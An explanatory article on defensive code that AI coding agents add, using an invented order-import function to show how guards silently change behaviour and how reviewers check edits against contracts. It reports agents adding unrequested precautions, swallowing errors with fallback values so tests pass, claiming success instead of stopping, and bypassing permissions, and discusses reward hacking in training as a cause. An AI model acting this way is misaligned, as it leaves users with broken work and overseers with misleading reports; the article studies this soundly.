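# Defensive code added by AI coding agents: telling a safeguard from a silent change in behaviour

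## What defensive code is and how it can change a program

Defensive code protects a program against bad inputs, failed operations or misuse. Each such protection is called a guard. Examples are a check that an email address contains an "@", a handler for a lost network connection, and a limit on how long the program waits for an answer. Textbooks have long recommended guards. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) describes the usual advice, which is to include as many checks as possible, even ones that the calling code already makes, because a check that does not help will at least do no harm.

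AI coding agents write guards too, often ones that nobody requested. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. A guard can do harm by rejecting an order that the program used to accept, or by substituting zero for a price that the program failed to find. The program will keep running and may still pass its tests. The reviewer has to work out whether the edit made the program safer or only changed its behaviour.

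### What a coding agent does

A repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes the agent's work in a repository as a loop of three phases in which it gathers context, takes action and verifies the results. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If told to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit those files and run the tests again. The agent's changes often reach a human colleague as a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review.

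The final check in this loop can only catch changes that the tests cover. If no test covers a customer with an unusual email address, the agent can change how the program handles that customer without failing any test.

### An example function

A function is a named piece of a program that other code can call. The function below, `import_order`, is an invented example in Python, and we will edit it in later sections. It takes in one order from a file sent by a partner shop.

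```python
def import_order(row, db, fraud, log):
    """Save one order from a partner's file and return its number.

    Raises OrderRefused if the shop must turn the order down for good.
    After any other exception, no order exists and the caller can retry.
    """
    name = row["name"].strip()
    email = row["email"].strip()
    if not name or "@" not in email:
        raise OrderRefused("name or email missing")
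    price = db.price_of(row["product"])
    if fraud.is_suspicious(email, price):
        raise OrderRefused("fraud check")
    log.info("saving order: %s, %s, %s", email, row["product"], price)
    return db.save_order(name, email, row["product"], price)
```

The function reads the customer's name and email address from `row`, trims stray spaces, and rejects the order if the name is empty or the address has no "@". It looks up the price in the shop's database. Then it sends the address and the price to a fraud-check service run by another company, and rejects the order if the service flags it as suspicious. Otherwise it writes a line to the log, which staff consult when something goes wrong, saves the order, and returns the order number.

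The `raise` statement produces an exception, a signal that an operation failed. An exception stops normal execution and passes from the function to its caller, then to that caller's caller, until some code handles it. If no code does, the program stops and prints an error message. In Python, a programmer handles exceptions by putting the lines that might fail in a `try` block and naming the kind of exception to catch after `except`. An example in the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* asks the user for a whole number and catches only `ValueError`, which Python raises when the input is not a whole number. The program then asks again, and the user can still quit with Control-C because that raises a different exception.

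`import_order` has no exception handler. If the database is down, `price_of` raises an exception, none of the later lines run, and the exception goes to the caller.

### Contracts and system boundaries

The text between the triple quotation marks gives most of the function's contract. A contract specifies which inputs a piece of code accepts and what the code must then do. Meyer, who built the programming language Eiffel around this idea, explains it with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The client's obligations correspond to the precondition, which is what must be true of the input, and the courier's to the postcondition, which is what must be true when the code finishes if the precondition was met.

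The precondition of `import_order` is that `row` holds text under the labels `name`, `email` and `product`. The postcondition is that the number the function returns belongs to an order saved at the price in the database. Under the contract, the caller discards the row after `OrderRefused` but keeps it and tries again later after any other exception. An edit that turns another exception into `OrderRefused` will therefore lose orders.

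Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who meets the stated conditions has a right to the result, and the supplier may not impose further conditions. A courier who quietly starts refusing packages over 3 kilograms has broken the contract, even if the new limit is sensible. An agent that adds a condition to `import_order` may be doing the same thing, or it may be enforcing a term that was already implied. Meyer allows for laws and common business practice, which apply to every contract of a certain kind without being written down. Real code has many such unwritten terms, and finding them is much of the work of judging an edit.

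It also matters where the data comes from. Khlebnikov and Lakos (2020), in *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation*, distinguish assumptions that always hold in a correctly written program from assumptions that depend on something outside it. A check on the first sort can only ever catch a programmer's mistake. It has no effect on what a correct program does, and the owner may remove it once confident that the code is sound. A check on data from outside is part of what the program is for, since bad input will keep arriving however good the code becomes. (Khlebnikov and Lakos keep the word "defensive" for the removable checks; in the wider sense that most programmers use, defensive code covers both.)

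A system boundary is a place where data enters the program from outside. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to instructing the company's models, gives user input and external APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) as examples. In `import_order`, the partner's row and the fraud service's answer both cross a boundary. The database is a less obvious case. Khlebnikov and Lakos would have the import program treat what it receives from the database as outside data if the shop updates the database program and the import program separately, because an old version of one may then end up exchanging data with a new version of the other.

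This distinction also corrects the textbook advice against redundant checks. A truly redundant check cannot change a program's results, because its condition never fails. It does add clutter, and Meyer objects that the extra software creates more things that can go wrong, which seem to call for still more checks. The guards that change a program's behaviour look redundant, but some real customer or failure triggers them.

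### Five kinds of edit

Five kinds of added caution recur throughout the rest of this subject. Each leaves `import_order` looking much as it did.

1. Stricter validation accepts a narrower range of inputs: customers with ordinary addresses notice nothing, but the function now refuses someone whose valid address does not fit the new pattern, which is a false rejection.
2. A broad exception handler catches every kind of failure, including ones its author did not foresee: the function still returns an order number, but when the price lookup fails the handler supplies a fallback value, such as a price of 0, and the caller never receives the exception.
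3. A timeout limits how long the program waits before it treats an operation as failed: orders still go through while the fraud service answers quickly, but on a busy day an order fails that the service would have cleared a second later.
4. A fail-closed default refuses whenever a check cannot finish: suspicious orders still end in `OrderRefused`, but now an outage at the fraud service does too, and the caller discards honest orders that it used to try again.
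5. Redacted logging removes or masks data before the program writes it to the log: the log still gains one line per order, but the line no longer holds the email address, and staff who search for a customer's order find nothing.

Programmers call the failure in the second item a swallowed error because the code catches the error and does not pass it on. The Python documentation warns against the habit that causes this, catching `Exception`, which matches almost every exception. It recommends naming specific types and letting unexpected exceptions pass to the caller. The opposite of the fourth item is failing open, which here would mean saving the order without a fraud check.

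Any of the five can be the right edit, depending on facts about the particular program. A timeout keeps one stuck service from holding up every other order, and masking keeps customers' addresses out of a file that many employees may be able to read. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 pairs of coding tasks from 50 open-source repositories, and the two versions in each pair differ by a single such fact. For instance, the repository might show that calls to some piece of code always run one after another, which makes a guard against two simultaneous writes unnecessary. If that fact were missing or reversed, the same guard might be sensible, so a reviewer cannot judge it from the added lines alone.

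### Why the changes are silent

A silent change is a change in behaviour that no error, failing test or note from the agent reveals. The edits above tend to be silent for three reasons. The function keeps its name and its signature (the list of inputs it takes), so the rest of the program can still call it as before. Ordinary inputs give the same results as before, so tests that use them pass. The new lines also look like good practice, so a reviewer who sees a timeout or a masked email address is likely to approve of it on sight.

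Luo and colleagues found that when an agent took a precaution that the available facts had made unnecessary, the run still passed the test of task completion 92.7% of the time. A reviewer can therefore infer very little about added caution from a successful test run. The figure includes needless backups and repeated test runs as well as guards in the code, so it is not the share of guards that alter a program's behaviour.

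In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes wanting to group a wiki's pages by topic with the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network. He reports that an agent given a job like this will usually also write a simpler method, such as grouping page titles alphabetically, to use if the first fails. The wiki shows groups of pages either way, so the person testing the idea may not know which method produced them. This is one engineer's experience and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, but it shows how a fallback can spoil an experiment while the program still appears to work.

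A crash is easier to deal with than a silent error because it is immediately visible. If the price lookup in the original `import_order` fails, the import stops with a message giving the line and type of error, and no order is created at the wrong price. With a fallback price of 0, the order goes out, and the first sign of trouble may be a gap in the accounts weeks later.

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) also distinguish loud defects, where the code raises an error, from silent ones, where it runs but returns a wrong answer. They gave agents 212 real programming tasks in which the original developer had introduced a defect that someone later repaired. Agents completed the task without introducing the defect in 18.5% of the loud cases and 12.5% of the silent ones. People had missed these defects too, with a median of 88 days between the original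 change and the repair.

### The danger of missing guards

Those low percentages also suggest the opposite danger. Across eleven models, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but in only 14.8% did they both complete the task and avoid the later defect. When five of the models were given a description of the defect, they repaired it 91.2% of the time. One of the human mistakes behind the study was in Pytest, which runs tests for Python programs. A contributor changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a separate folder of installed packages, so that it looked for Python's standard marker file. Environments made by conda, a widely used package manager, didn't have that file, so Pytest began to pick up test files from inside installed packages.

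A missing guard can do far more damage than that. Google attributed its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 to new code without appropriate error handling (quoted in Willison, 2025). The code sat unused until someone inserted a policy change with unintended blank fields. The change spread around the world within seconds, the code tried to use a missing value, and the affected programs crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region. The crashes made the fault obvious but did not prevent the outage. A well-known list of security risks includes a category for such errors, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*).

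Removing guards is therefore not a general remedy. Claude Opus 5 avoided later defects more often than any other model that Patel and colleagues tested, but it also took unnecessary precautions more often than any other model in *ParanoiaEval*. One model doesn't establish a general pattern, but it would be rash to assume that an agent that writes fewer guards has better judgement about where they belong.

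The form of a guard matters as well as its presence. Many languages have an `assert` statement, which raises an error or stops the program if a condition is false. The program's owner can switch these checks off to make the program run faster. Khlebnikov and Lakos report, from internal records at Bloomberg, that major outages often arise because programmers used such removable checks on data from outside the program. If an agent changed the name and email check in `import_order` to an `assert`, the function would work correctly in tests run with assertions on, but on a server with assertions off it would save orders from customers whom nobody could contact.

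## How often AI agents add defensive code, and why

Nobody appears to have measured how often coding agents add guards that change what a program does. *ParanoiaEval* comes closest. In it, Luo and colleagues found needless precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. Reviewers can therefore expect to see them often, but it is unknown how many of them change a program's behaviour. Several studies also found that agents wrote too few guards.

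### What programmers report

Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made the complaint famous when he wrote on X on 9 October 2025 that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". In a second post, he parodied the code an agent might write to divide one number by another. One programmer replied that models replaced unexpected values with made-up ones so that a function could never fail. Another had found Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than earlier models that swallowed exceptions. Almost 7,000 people liked the first post, so the habit is evidently familiar, but neither post measures how often it occurs.

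Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, observes in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that a model that finds a failure in one place tends to add a defence there. For example, if a program sometimes stores a malformed record, the model will write code to handle malformed records wherever the program reads them. He would rather change the code that stores the records so that it cannot produce a malformed one. Even after he does this, he finds that models still add code to handle errors that can no longer occur.

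He expects the problem to grow as programmers run agents in loops, where another program keeps sending the agent back to work until that program judges the task finished. Each pass can add another small defence, which makes the code harder to understand but seem more robust. He thinks code produced in this hands-off way has become worse since autumn 2025, though he presents that as a matter of taste. He also quotes Karpathy, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

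DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied the problem more systematically. In tests that ran up to November 2025, its researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, including misread business rules, security holes, duplicated code and poor error handling. In the error-handling failures, agents wrote just enough error handling to keep an application running from end to end, without telling the user when something had gone wrong. In a journal application, a button meant to produce an AI summary of the day's entry left the user looking at "Generating…" indefinitely, because the code caught the error and wrote it to a console that only developers open. In another case, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the summary service, so the call failed and the user got a stock sentence about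 having had a good day.

The researchers used the applications themselves, so they could notice silent failures of this kind. But the applications were new, so there was no earlier version that an edit could break. The researchers also give no rates.

User complaints are another source of evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 reports in the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding products and models and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of them of high or critical severity. They conclude that agents that cannot complete a task often suppress errors or claim success instead of stopping. Most of the common categories, such as deleted files and bypassed permissions, have little to do with defensive code. The reports also include silent changes only if somebody noticed them. One developer discovered that an agent had set up a needlessly expensive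 database when a bill for $2,400 arrived six months later. The reports can't be used to calculate a rate either, because people don't file one when a session goes well.

### Evidence of missing guards

CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, has reported the same finding in two opposite ways. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. It found 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the other. Gaps in error handling, including missing null checks (tests for an absent value) and missing guardrails, were nearly twice as common in the AI group. But *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, the company's sponsored article on Stack Overflow's blog, reported that AI pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors.

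The report is the better source, and *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, from the news site Help Net Security, also describes error-handling gaps that nearly doubled. Citing the sponsored article as evidence that agents are over-cautious gets the result backwards, because these gaps are places where error handling is missing.

CodeRabbit could not confirm who wrote each pull request in its report, so the "human" group may include some AI code. The report classified issues in each pull request and does not describe running the old and new versions of a program to compare them. A classifier might flag a handler that swallows an error, but the ten headline findings do not include a count of unnecessary guards.

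Two narrower studies also found too little caution. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined 450 construction-safety scripts written by three models, including GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the models largely failed to include basic protections such as `try` and `except` blocks. These are small, older models writing scripts from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about how a current agent edits an established program. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) covers 387 pull requests that changed build files, which contain the instructions for assembling a program, and lists a lack of error handling among the main problems that agents introduced. The pattern is similar for logging. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents changed logging less often than humans did in 58.4% of repositories.

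None of this contradicts Karpathy or Ronacher. In the same pull request, an agent can wrap a harmless line in an exception handler and forget to check the partner's data. A study that counts only omissions will include the missing check but not the unnecessary handler.

### Counting precautions and handlers

*ParanoiaEval* counts superfluous work. Its most relevant tasks are 50 pairs in which a fact about the repository rules out a failure. In one pair, the agent must replace an expression with `int.bit_count()`, which Python added in version 3.10. One version of the repository supports only Python 3.10 and later, so a fallback for older versions is unnecessary. The other version contains a note that a separate tool, still built for Python 3.8, copies these files.

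When the fact ruled out the failure, agents still guarded against it in 30.2% of runs on average, ranging from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5. About two thirds of the 50 tasks concern guards in code, such as type checks, locks and fallbacks, and most of the others concern precautions such as backups. An AI judge decided whether each run contained a needless precaution, and it agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 test cases. Twenty experienced developers also rated completed runs from this group without seeing the judge's verdicts. They would have accepted 45% of the runs with a needless precaution without changes, compared with 78% of the other runs.

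The 30.2% covers only guards against failures that cannot happen, so it does not measure how often agents silently change behaviour. These guards usually alter nothing, although a broad exception handler written for an impossible failure will also catch possible ones. The rate of silent changes could be higher than 30.2%, because the figure leaves out guards against possible failures. For example, if an agent tightened the email check in `import_order` so that it rejected valid customers, the edit might not be counted. The automatic test in each task checked only whether the agent had completed the job.

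*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) came closest to counting exception handlers. The researchers sorted the lines that agents had added in merged pull requests by type. In Python, 1,356 of about 28,200 lines, or roughly 5%, belonged to `try` and `except` constructs; in Java the share was about 2%. They labelled each line by its innermost construct, so an assignment inside a handler counts as an assignment, and the share of code inside handlers must be higher than these figures. They did not make the same count for human programmers, so the figures don't show whether agents write more handlers than people do. They also did not judge whether the handlers were necessary.

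The study's main result is that tests never ran 81.0% of the exception-handling lines in Python and 86.0% of those in Java, compared with 63.1% and 16.1% of ordinary assignments. Handler code runs only when something fails, and few tests cause failures. Agents did not reliably fill this gap, since they changed tests in only 49.6% of the pull requests that changed non-test code. The study could not detect silent changes in behaviour, but it does show that a new handler is one of the likelier places for tests to miss one.

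### Breaking changes and reverts

Two larger studies compared the consequences of agents' changes with those of human ones. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes, which are edits that can stop other code from working with the edited code. Their tool reconstructed each changed piece of Python before and after the edit and searched for 17 patterns, such as a renamed function or an altered parameter. It flagged 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of humans'. The balance varied with the kind of task:

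| Kind of task | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without meaning to change its behaviour) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The tool could find almost no silent changes in behaviour. It would flag none of the five edits to `import_order` in the previous section, because they all keep the function's name and inputs. The higher rates for refactoring and chores are still a reason for care, because that work alters code that other code already depends on. Agents may also make more silent changes in such work, but that is a guess.

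In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) checked whether maintainers reverted (undid) merged pull requests within 90 days. The full collection contains 37,623 pull requests from five agents and humans. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of merged pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin and 11.5% of those by humans. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. These results are evidence against the general claim that agents' code is worse, but people choose which tasks to give each agent, and Codex may have received easier ones. The data also end in July 2025, several generations of models ago.

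A silent change leads to a revert only if somebody discovers it in time and undoes it openly. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, so he would miss cases where a maintainer quietly rewrote a bad handler. Ninety days is also a short time to look for reverts, since the defects that Patel and colleagues collected took a median of 88 days to repair. Kraishan also measured branches and nesting, which are weak evidence of guards because guards tend to add both. Claude Code had the most of both, but its pull requests were also about eight times as long as those of the other groups.

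### Possible causes

Karpathy suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts, but he wrote that he did not know what the AI companies were doing. Reinforcement learning could easily produce the habit. Suppose a training task includes a test that calls a function to import an order and passes if the function returns an order number. If the agent has misspelt the name of a database table, the price lookup raises an exception and the test fails. If the agent adds a handler that supplies a price of 0, the same faulty code passes, and training strengthens the habit of writing such handlers. A test that also checked the price would discourage the habit. Whether the explanation is right therefore depends on how good the tests in training are, and AI companies keep most of those private.

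Evidence about tests makes the explanation plausible. Ordinary test suites seldom run exception handlers, and in *ParanoiaEval* nearly all the runs with a needless precaution still passed. A grader that relied on tests like these would be unlikely to penalise the habit, but that explains only why training might fail to remove it. Luo and colleagues tested only released models. A direct test would compare the guards that one model writes before and after reinforcement learning.

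A second possible cause is imitation. Models learn first from existing code, which must include many tutorials that wrap every example in a handler, and from textbook advice to check everything. *AI builds, We Analyze* cites earlier research in which flaws in the training data of open-source coding agents reappeared in their output, so models can acquire bad habits this way. But the same process would also teach them to leave guards out, since plenty of published code has none. Nor does imitation easily explain why two models from one company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, differ almost fourfold on the *ParanoiaEval* tasks above, unless their training data differed a great deal. No one has traced a needless guard back to a tutorial, so this cause remains conjecture.

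A third explanation is that agents do not know what the rest of the program guarantees. An agent that reads only `import_order` cannot tell whether the caller has already checked the email address. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, gives the example of a model that adds a null check when the real fault is that the value should never have been null. This is the developers' impression, but *ParanoiaEval* tests the explanation with paired tasks that differ only in whether the agent can find the guarantee. Agents took the precaution in 39.2% of runs when they could not find it and in 30.2% when they could. Ignorance therefore accounts for part of the behaviour, but about three quarters of the original rate remained when the guarantee was available. The guarantee made no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5.

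The explanation could still be right, because the agents may not have taken in the fact. Two experts had checked that an agent would come across it during each task, but an agent can come across a fact in a repository without connecting it to the guard it is about to write. A result from another group of tasks fits this reading. When the user's instruction itself limited how much checking or other work to do, the rate of excess fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. Luo and colleagues warn that the location of the fact and the kind of precaution changed together in these comparisons, so they cannot say which one made the difference. Separating the two would require putting the same fact in the repository for some runs and in the instruction for others.

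Vague requests for safety cannot be the whole cause of needless precautions. Luo and colleagues saw them from every model, even though their brief instructions did not ask for safety and they had removed the repositories' instruction files for coding assistants. Such requests may well lead models to add more precautions, however. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) gives the example of a short function that reports a file's type. After one round of improvement for security, the function still pasted the file's name into a system command, so an attacker could hide a command in the name. After two more rounds, the model had switched to a safer way of running the command, put the name through a quoting function and added a second exception handler.

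The paper presents this as over-engineering, but the last version also silently changes behaviour. The safer call closes the security hole without any quoting and passes the file name on unchanged, so any quotation marks already added become part of the name. Python's quoting function adds them to any name that contains an accented letter. The earlier version could handle a file called `résumé.pdf`, but the last version looks for a name with quotation marks in it and finds nothing.

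## Deciding whether an edit is a regression

A program that can no longer find `résumé.pdf` has clearly lost functionality. Most added guards are harder to judge, because the reviewer does not know whether the affected inputs were ever supposed to work. The reviewer has to work out the old code's contract and check the new code against it. If the new code breaks the contract, the reviewer estimates whether the guard does more good than harm, and then finds out who has to approve the change.

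### Recovering the contract

Few functions have a complete written contract, so the reviewer has to assemble one. The request shows what the user wanted to change. Documentation, including the docstring (the text in triple quotation marks), usually describes the function's main guarantees. Declared types limit the kind of value a function takes, but a type such as "text" allows any email address. Tests record the expected results for particular inputs. Callers show what other code does with each result, and stored data shows what the program has accepted in the past. If the shop's database contains orders from `o'brien@example.com`, a new pattern that bans apostrophes will reject an existing customer's address.

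When these sources conflict, the request takes priority on whatever it explicitly mentions. *SpecGuard* (2026), a method for finding coding tasks whose tests contradict their description, also treats the description as authoritative. It works out the intended behaviour without looking at the tests, since they may contain accidental or deliberate errors. But a request to "make the import more robust" mentions no particular input, so it doesn't give an agent permission to make the import reject inputs it used to accept.

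Anything the request doesn't mention should keep working for the people and programs that currently use it. Working callers and stored data therefore take priority over documentation. If a caller relies on behaviour that the documentation rules out, the agent should preserve that behaviour and report the conflict. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that agents handle coding conventions in a similar way, by following the existing code and listing each inconsistency with the documentation in their final reply. Two agents given this instruction reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

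Documentation takes priority over tests because a test covers only the inputs its author thought of. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case, parse_crontab, in which an agent's change passed the tests for its own task and the next one but fixed only the symptoms those tests exercised. An agent later failed a task when it built on this code, but succeeded when it built on the human developers' version.

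The current code is the weakest evidence of intent, even when every other source agrees with it. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which describes a tool for rebuilding existing apps, notes that several sources can share a bug that nobody chose. The tool therefore resolves an ambiguity by itself only if the sources agree and somebody has also stated the intention, for example in a comment. Otherwise it asks a person. Neither of the two apps in the evaluation contained such a comment, so a reviewer who follows this rule should expect to ask often. The rule also applies when an agent changes old behaviour because it assumes the behaviour was a mistake.

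When documentation and tests call for different behaviour, an agent may choose between them without saying so. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) describes a way to find out which source a model tends to follow. The model receives conflicting documentation and tests, and its code is then run against two hidden sets of tests, one for each behaviour. An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for such checks, since Ferdous and colleagues found that confidence scores were bad at predicting which changes might break other code.

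A model can help draft the contract. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) had models write preconditions and postconditions from a function's documentation, signature and surrounding file. The preconditions generally matched the developers' intent. One example is a function that finds a number's largest prime factor, whose author assumed that callers would pass only non-prime numbers greater than 1. An earlier method had asked models for postconditions alone, and a checking tool then reported a bug for the input 1, although the function was correct. An agent that overlooks a precondition can make the same mistake and add a guard against an input that no caller sends.

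The draft contract must describe the code as it was before the edit. A contract drafted from the edited version will include the new guard among its preconditions, so the edit will pass automatically. *VerusEval* (2026), which scores formal contracts written by models, closes a similar loophole by giving a contract credit for ruling out a wrong output only if the contract still allows the valid input that led to that output.

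### The contract of `import_order`

For every row that meets the precondition, with text under all three labels, the contract allows these outcomes:

| Situation | Required outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The name is not empty, the address contains "@", the price lookup works and the fraud service clears the order | The function saves one order at the database price and returns its number | Docstring and code |
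| The name is empty or the address has no "@" | `OrderRefused`, and no order exists | Docstring and code |
| The fraud service flags the order | `OrderRefused`, and no order exists | Docstring and code |
| The database or the fraud service fails | A different exception, and no order exists | Docstring, and a caller that keeps the row and tries again |
| The function is about to save an order | A log line with the address, product and price | Code, and staff who search the log by address |

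The staff's searches appear nowhere in the docstring. A reviewer learns about them only by asking who reads the log.

The contract sets no limit on how long the fraud service may take to answer, and it leaves open whether the shop should refuse an order for an unknown product or try it again later. *SpecGuard* returns "inconclusive" when a task description does not determine the behaviour that a test demands, and a reviewer should do the same here. An agent that needs to settle one of these terms should ask the function's owner, because any guard it writes without asking will add a term to the contract.

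### Checking the edit against the contract

An edited function replaces the old one, and long-established theory covers when one piece of code can safely replace another. Meyer compares the replacement to a subcontractor, who must honour what the main contractor promised the client. The subcontractor can demand less or deliver more without harming the client, but breaks the promise by demanding more, which strengthens the precondition, or by delivering less, which weakens the postcondition.

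In symbols, where the arrow means "whenever the left side is true, so is the right":

```
old precondition   ⇒  new precondition
new postcondition  ⇒  old postcondition   (for inputs that met the old precondition)
```

An edit preserves behaviour if the function still accepts every input it accepted before and, for each one, produces only outcomes that the old contract allowed. Otherwise, the edit is a regression unless the owner has decided to change the contract.

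Meyer's language Eiffel enforces these rules when a programmer replaces an inherited function. The programmer can add alternatives to the old precondition and guarantees to the old postcondition, but cannot remove anything from either. Python doesn't enforce the rules, so the reviewer has to check them.

Liskov and Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* gives the same two rules for deciding when objects of one type can stand in for objects of another. It adds that the replacement may not raise new kinds of exception, because callers will not be ready for them. Its examples also show that an unchanged signature is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour. A stack and a queue can both have `put` and `get` methods with identical signatures, but a stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest. A program written for a stack will probably go wrong if it receives a queue.

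A stack can replace a bag, which is a collection that may return any of its items. A stack always returns its newest item, which the bag could also have returned, so code written to work with any bag still works. But replacing 64-bit integers with 32-bit ones makes some calls fail that used to succeed. A guard that refuses valid orders causes the same kind of failure.

In Wayne's easily applied version of the principle, the replacement should pass all of the original's black-box tests, which check only inputs and results. For an agent's edit, this means running the tests as they stood before the agent touched them. A failure is strong evidence of a regression, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the edit is safe. Richter and Wehrheim formally define a program as buggy if it gives the wrong result for even one valid input. A reviewer can therefore stop looking after finding one such input,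 but a proof that the edit is harmless would have to cover every valid input.

The five edits to `import_order` give these results:

| Edit | Situation | Old outcome | New outcome | Contract kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter validation | A valid address does not fit the new pattern | Order saved | `OrderRefused` | No |
| Broad handler with a price of 0 | The price lookup fails | Exception, caller retries | Order saved at price 0 | No |
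| Timeout on the fraud check | The answer comes a second too late | Order saved | Exception, caller retries | Unclear, because the contract has no time limit |
| Fail-closed default | The fraud service is down | Exception, caller retries | `OrderRefused`, caller discards the row | No |
| Redacted logging | The function saves an order | Log line with the address | Log line without it | No, because staff search by address |

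Stricter validation breaks a function's contract if the function now returns `OrderRefused` for rows that were previously guaranteed to produce an order. The change can be described as a weaker postcondition, because the function still takes any text but no longer guarantees an order for those rows. It can equally be described as a stronger precondition, because the function now requires a narrower kind of address.

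The contract has to allow exceptions only for actual failures. If it allowed them at any time, for any reason, a version of `import_order` that always raised one would pass. The owner also has to decide whether a slow answer, as in the timeout case, counts as a failure.

Microsoft uses similar rules for its .NET programming platform. Its *Change rules for compatibility* forbids narrowing the range of values that a function accepts, widening the range that it returns, or changing a default value. It also forbids raising a new exception in a situation that existing programs can already reach, but allows a more specific version of the old exception, since existing handlers will still catch it. A few changes need individual judgement, such as parsing input differently and raising new exceptions, even where the documentation never described the parsing. In these cases, the .NET team considers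 how predictable, obvious and consistent the old behaviour was.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

The .NET rule on parsing touches on a serious objection to the whole method, which is that callers also rely on behaviour that no contract mentions. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law, which holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not the contract covers it. Their example is a hash-based set, which returns its items in no guaranteed order. Programmers write code that depends on the order anyway. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, and some code now uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers.

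`import_order` could easily acquire a dependency of this kind. Suppose a partner sometimes sends a file with no `email` column. Those rows don't meet the precondition, so the contract doesn't cover them. In practice, Python raises a `KeyError`, the caller keeps the rows because the exception is not `OrderRefused`, and an employee adds the missing addresses by hand. An agent then adds a check that raises `OrderRefused` if a label is missing. The check doesn't violate the contract, but the caller now discards the rows before the employee sees them.

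Hyrum's law is the prediction that, with enough users, every observable behaviour of a system will have someone depending on it. It doesn't follow that programmers must preserve every behaviour. If they had to, no edit could pass, because even making a function faster might break a program that depended on its speed. Google's engineers treat the law as a reason to include the work of finding and repairing whatever a change breaks when weighing up that change.

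The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have a stricter but still workable policy. The kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* collects statements by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development. He counts a change as a regression if it breaks something a real user does, even if the documentation never promised it or the old behaviour was a bug. In 2019 he reverted a correct improvement to how the kernel read and wrote data, because it had exposed an old bug elsewhere and a user's upgrade had failed.

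Torvalds does allow behaviour to change, however. The kernel now prints zeros in several fields of a status file, in some cases because the old values leaked information. Programs that read the file still work, so he does not object. He treats a changed result in an artificial test as a warning, and as a regression only if it affects somebody's actual use.

Torvalds and Meyer would disagree about the rows with no `email` column. For Meyer, a caller who violates the precondition has a bug, and the function may do anything in response. Torvalds would side with the employee whose routine had stopped working. The right choice depends largely on who can repair the caller. Linux users often cannot change the programs they run, so the kernel has to keep those programs working. Kernel developers change internal interfaces all the time, but whoever changes one must also repair the code that used the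 old version. Likewise, a shop that owns both `import_order` and its only caller can edit the two together. It cannot edit its partners' programs, so it should preserve the behaviour they rely on, as Torvalds would.

A reviewer can deal with Hyrum's law by checking what actually depends on the old behaviour before judging the edit. The reviewer can search the code for callers, ask who reads the logs, and check whether stored data contains inputs that the guard would reject. If something does depend on the old behaviour, that behaviour is part of the contract until the owner decides otherwise. These checks may take an hour for a private function. A public library has too many users to ask, so Microsoft relies on general rules and tells developers what they may not depend on, such as the wording of error messages.

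### Weighing gain against loss

An edit that breaks the contract may still be worth having. A rough calculation in money or another common unit shows whether it is:

```
net benefit = harmful cases stopped × harm per case
            − valid cases refused × cost per refusal
            − cost of failures found later
```

Suppose an agent adds a stricter email check to `import_order`, which the shop calls 1,000,000 times a month. Each month, the check stops 18 harmful orders that the old version would have accepted. Each would have cost the shop $500, so the gain is $9,000 a month. The check also refuses 0.2% of valid orders, which is about 2,000 a month because almost all orders are valid. At $8 each in lost profit and staff time, these refusals cost about $16,000. The shop is about $7,000 a month worse off, even if no further failures are found.

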